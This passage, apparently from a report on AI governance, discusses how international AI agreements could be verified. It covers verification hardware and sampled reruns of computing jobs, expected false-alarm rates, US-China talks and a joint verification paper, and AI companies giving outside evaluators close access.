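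Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Data centres would contain simple hardware built only for verification, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked would run the private computations. Inspectors could have it rerun a sample of jobs and receive only the verdict. They would need to trust the building and its chips, but they would not see the operator's code. Harack and colleagues expect that early research and changes in government policy could reduce both the cost and the security concerns. They are less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons, because such rules face severe political obstacles.

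This partly answers Daley, because inspectors could rerun more jobs without seeing more secrets. The protection weakens when a result does not match, because inspectors would then want to examine the code and data behind it. In the earlier example of a cluster with 100,000 chips, inspectors would rerun 291 segments a year. If 1% of honest reruns failed because of rounding or missing data, that site would have about three false alarms a year. An operator would therefore have good reason to make its work easier to repeat.

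### What the United States and China might accept

Presidents Trump and Xi made government talks on AI one of the main results of their Beijing summit in May 2026. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition between the two countries leaves these talks vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and security. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends a modest approach called "AI safety in parallel". If each country did its safety work at home, it would not have to admit the other's inspectors, but it would give the other side less proof.

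On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers, including several from each country. The paper draws on past cooperation to explore what verification between the two countries could and could not achieve. It then examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, such as "this site did not train a model above 10^25 FLOP last year" rather than "our AI is safe". It discusses three complementary approaches. Broadly, oversight relies on people who examine a developer's work, proof on technical evidence that a claim is true, and infrastructure on the chips and data centres themselves.

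Shih and colleagues think verification could expand the scope for cooperation, but they don't present any of these approaches as ready for a treaty. Some methods are more mature than others, and finding practical arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with authorities and industry. They also consider how to develop verification technology that both sides trust, since American and Chinese inspectors would have little reason to believe a sensor designed only by the other country.

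AI companies have begun to let outsiders in voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described similar agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work there within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

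These arrangements show that a developer can give outsiders close access and still protect some of its secrets. They are a weaker precedent for inspection by a foreign government, because the companies chose to admit these evaluators, whereas a bank examiner has a legal right to be there. The evaluators also study models and safety practices rather than count chips. The redaction rules may be the most useful part for treaty negotiators, as a working example of managed access. But a treaty would need someone other than the operator to decide what is confidential, since an operator that had broken the rules could redact the evidence.
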